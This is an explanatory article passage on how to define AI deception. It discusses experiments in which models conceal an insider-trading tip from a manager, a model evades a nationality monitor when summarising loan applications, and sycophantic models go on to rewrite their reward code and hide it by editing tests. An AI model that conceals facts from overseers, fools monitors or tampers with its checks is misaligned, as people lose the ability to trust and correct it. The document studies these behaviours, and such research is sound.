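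Conversations provide little evidence of this kind, because a model that only talks takes no other actions that could contradict its words. Smith and colleagues say that studying AI agents, which use software tools, might solve this problem, but they warn that apparent deception by agents is often just as hard to label correctly, because what looks like a clever trick may be only a reflex. In one example they discuss, a model wrote summaries of loan applications for another copy of itself to judge. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a habit and was not planning to conceal anything, but they say that only further investigation could settle the matter.

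They also consider the simpler goal of detecting statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of its purpose. This would miss much of what a behavioural definition covers. Starace and colleagues built a game character to mislead players about how to reach their goals, and 95.8% of its deception was misdirection (mostly true statements with a misleading slant) rather than invention.

### Can experiments separate a false answer from a motive?

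In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov criticised the 2023 definition more directly. He considers it useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model acted as it did. He is an independent researcher, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

He imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will make the trade and hide it. This looks like deceit, but the system arrived at the cover-up by chance, not because it would mislead anyone.

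Shkolnikov then ran experiments on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured the probability of each possible answer before the model answered, so he could distinguish the answer a model was most likely to give from the one it happened to give.

His guessing game tests whether a model's report of an earlier choice shows that it made one. He gives the model ten numbered options and tells it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contains the same text up to that point, so the model is in the same state each time and cannot have made different secret choices. When he later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt supplied a secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. An answer that changes between questions is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding something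 or had changed its mind.

In another experiment, the models read a log of equipment faults and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, favouring likelier ones. In most cases the settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, and some of these came from a model that had given the true answer a higher probability. A single false report may therefore be due to chance, which lends some support to the survey's insistence on systematic behaviour.

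The stock-trading experiments come closest to testing whether models are sensitive to their audience. In the scenario, which Scheurer and colleagues devised in 2023, a trading program called Alpha receives a tip about an unannounced merger, buys shares, and then has to answer questions from its manager, Amy. In Shkolnikov's version, Amy either already knows about the tip or doesn't, and the answer makes no difference to the profit. The table shows how much more the models favoured concealing the tip when Amy did not know.

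| Questions | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 points | 13 points |
| Where "no" conceals the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| Where "yes" conceals the tip | 8 points | 1 point |

(The figures are percentage points of probability.)

What the manager knew therefore affected both models' answers, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. The effect may have a simpler explanation than an attempt to mislead the manager. The sentence saying that Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha received it, and this repetition alone could make the true answer more likely. A follow-up experiment with different wording did not establish that a change in Amy's beliefs caused the effect.

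Shkolnikov also tested whether profit motivated the concealment. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit, but still raised it by 3 points when concealment forfeited the profit. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A trader who cared only about returns would have become more candid in the second case. This result is exploratory, because his checks suggested that the models had not reliably identified which answer would cost money.

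In the last experiment, he gave Alpha a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, and in one of the two conditions he also explicitly told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The result suggests that much of the deception in such scenarios may come from the person who writes the prompt, though he had not preregistered the experiment's design.

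Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows a deceptive goal belonging to the model itself. Whether the goal is the model's own matters for deciding if the model is an independent threat, but a definition of deception shouldn't require it. An employee who misleads a customer on her boss's orders has still deceived the customer. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for this, since the objective may come from outside. He also treats poker as a useful baseline, because a program that misrepresents its hand can win more. So this narrower account doesn't exclude bluffing either.

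### What would a narrower definition miss?

The survey includes two kinds of behaviour that intentional definitions may leave out, though Park and colleagues concede that both are disputed. One is the repetition of common misconceptions. On Ward's test, a model believes a misconception if it acts as though the misconception is true, so it fails the third condition. Shkolnikov points out that a model can reproduce a misconception, or an error from a Wikipedia article, without deceitful intent. Excluding these cases seems right, since a person who repeated such an error in good faith would not be deceiving anyone.

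The other is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with its user whatever the user thinks. Suppose a user gives a wrong answer to a sum and the chatbot says it is right. If the chatbot answers correctly when asked the same sum without a suggested answer, it probably has the accurate picture that Summerfield and colleagues require. But if it would have agreed with the user whatever the right answer was, then by Ward's test it does not believe what it says.

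It is harder to decide whether a chatbot that flatters a user intends to influence him. Training often rewards a chatbot when people approve of its answers. One could train another copy with raters who approve of everything and see whether it still flatters them. If it doesn't, the first copy learned to flatter to gain approval. But once trained, a chatbot may keep flattering a user who has just asked for blunt criticism. Someone who looks for intention within a single conversation would then call the flattery a habit, and the definition would exclude the case.

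That could matter a good deal, because sycophancy may be more harmful than anything the game programs did. Smith and colleagues mention the concern that flattering chatbots worsen delusions in vulnerable people.

Sycophancy might also lead to something more deliberate. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that began with flattering the user. In rare cases, models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward and edited tests to hide the change, although nobody had trained them to do this. A regulator who waited for proof of intention could miss the early stages, which is a good reason to monitor sycophancy whether or not one calls it deception.

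### The same five cases under each condition

The table compares the survey's definition with four conditions that could narrow it. The benefit column uses the condition that the November 2025 survey *AI Deception* restored. The intention column requires all three of Ward's conditions. Behaviour is audience-sensitive if it would change with the system's information about its target's beliefs. The last condition holds if the target has not agreed to a game in which others may mislead it in this way. The second row assumes that AlphaStar did feint.

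| Case | Meets the 2023 definition? | Benefits the signaller? | Intentional? | Audience-sensitive? | Without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus bluffs and wins the pot | Yes, if beliefs come in degrees | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| AlphaStar feints and draws troops away | Yes, if it does so regularly | Yes | Unclear | Untested | No |
| CICERO promises to defend England | Probably | Probably | Unclear without logs | Untested | No |
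| A stick insect passes for a twig | Yes, if the definition covers animals and birds have beliefs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot agrees with a mistaken user | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the test | Yes | Yes |

No single condition clearly excludes both the insect and the bluff, the two cases said to make the definition too broad. Requiring intention excludes only the insect, and requiring a lack of consent excludes only the bluff. Requiring sensitivity to the audience might exclude both, but only if Pluribus's general allowance for what opponents could infer doesn't count as such sensitivity.

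AlphaStar's feint is intentional on Ward's test only if the program makes it to cause the opponent's response. If AlphaStar copied the movement from human players and would make it even if the opponent were certain to respond the same way without it, the feint is a habit and not intentional. To find out, someone would have to retrain the program with the opponent's response fixed.

CICERO's promise to England probably meets the first of Ward's conditions, because one of CICERO's filters compared messages by how the recipient was likely to respond. Whether it meets the third condition depends on whether CICERO was planning to defend England when it sent the message. Starace and colleagues say CICERO meets the whole definition, both in what it told players about its plans and in letting them think it was human, but they do not examine this promise. The "no" under consent applies only to the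 promise, because nobody in the league had agreed to be misled about playing against a program.

To test whether CICERO responds to what England knows, researchers could restore the conversation and add a message in which England says that Germany has revealed the plan to invade the North Sea. If CICERO makes the same promise anyway, it is probably not responding to what England knows. If CICERO changes its story, the result is harder to interpret, because it learned to write from people, and people would change their story too.

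The insect fails the intention test because it cannot change its appearance when the appearance stops working, although its descendants might evolve a different one. If retraining a program counts as evidence of what the program intended, then evolution should count as evidence of what the insect intended, unless there is a reason to treat the two differently. The most natural reason is that Ward's definition applies to an individual agent, but then a trained program that no longer learns should also have to pass the test without retraining.

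The chatbot gets a "yes" for audience sensitivity because a sycophantic answer depends directly on what the user seems to believe. This may seem surprising, since most people would consider flattery less calculated than a bluff. A good teacher's explanation also depends on what the student seems to believe, so this condition can only narrow a definition that already requires a false belief. The chatbot gains nothing from the conversation itself. One could count the approval that similar answers earned in training as a benefit, or the satisfied customer that the company keeps, but the second benefits the company, not the chatbot.
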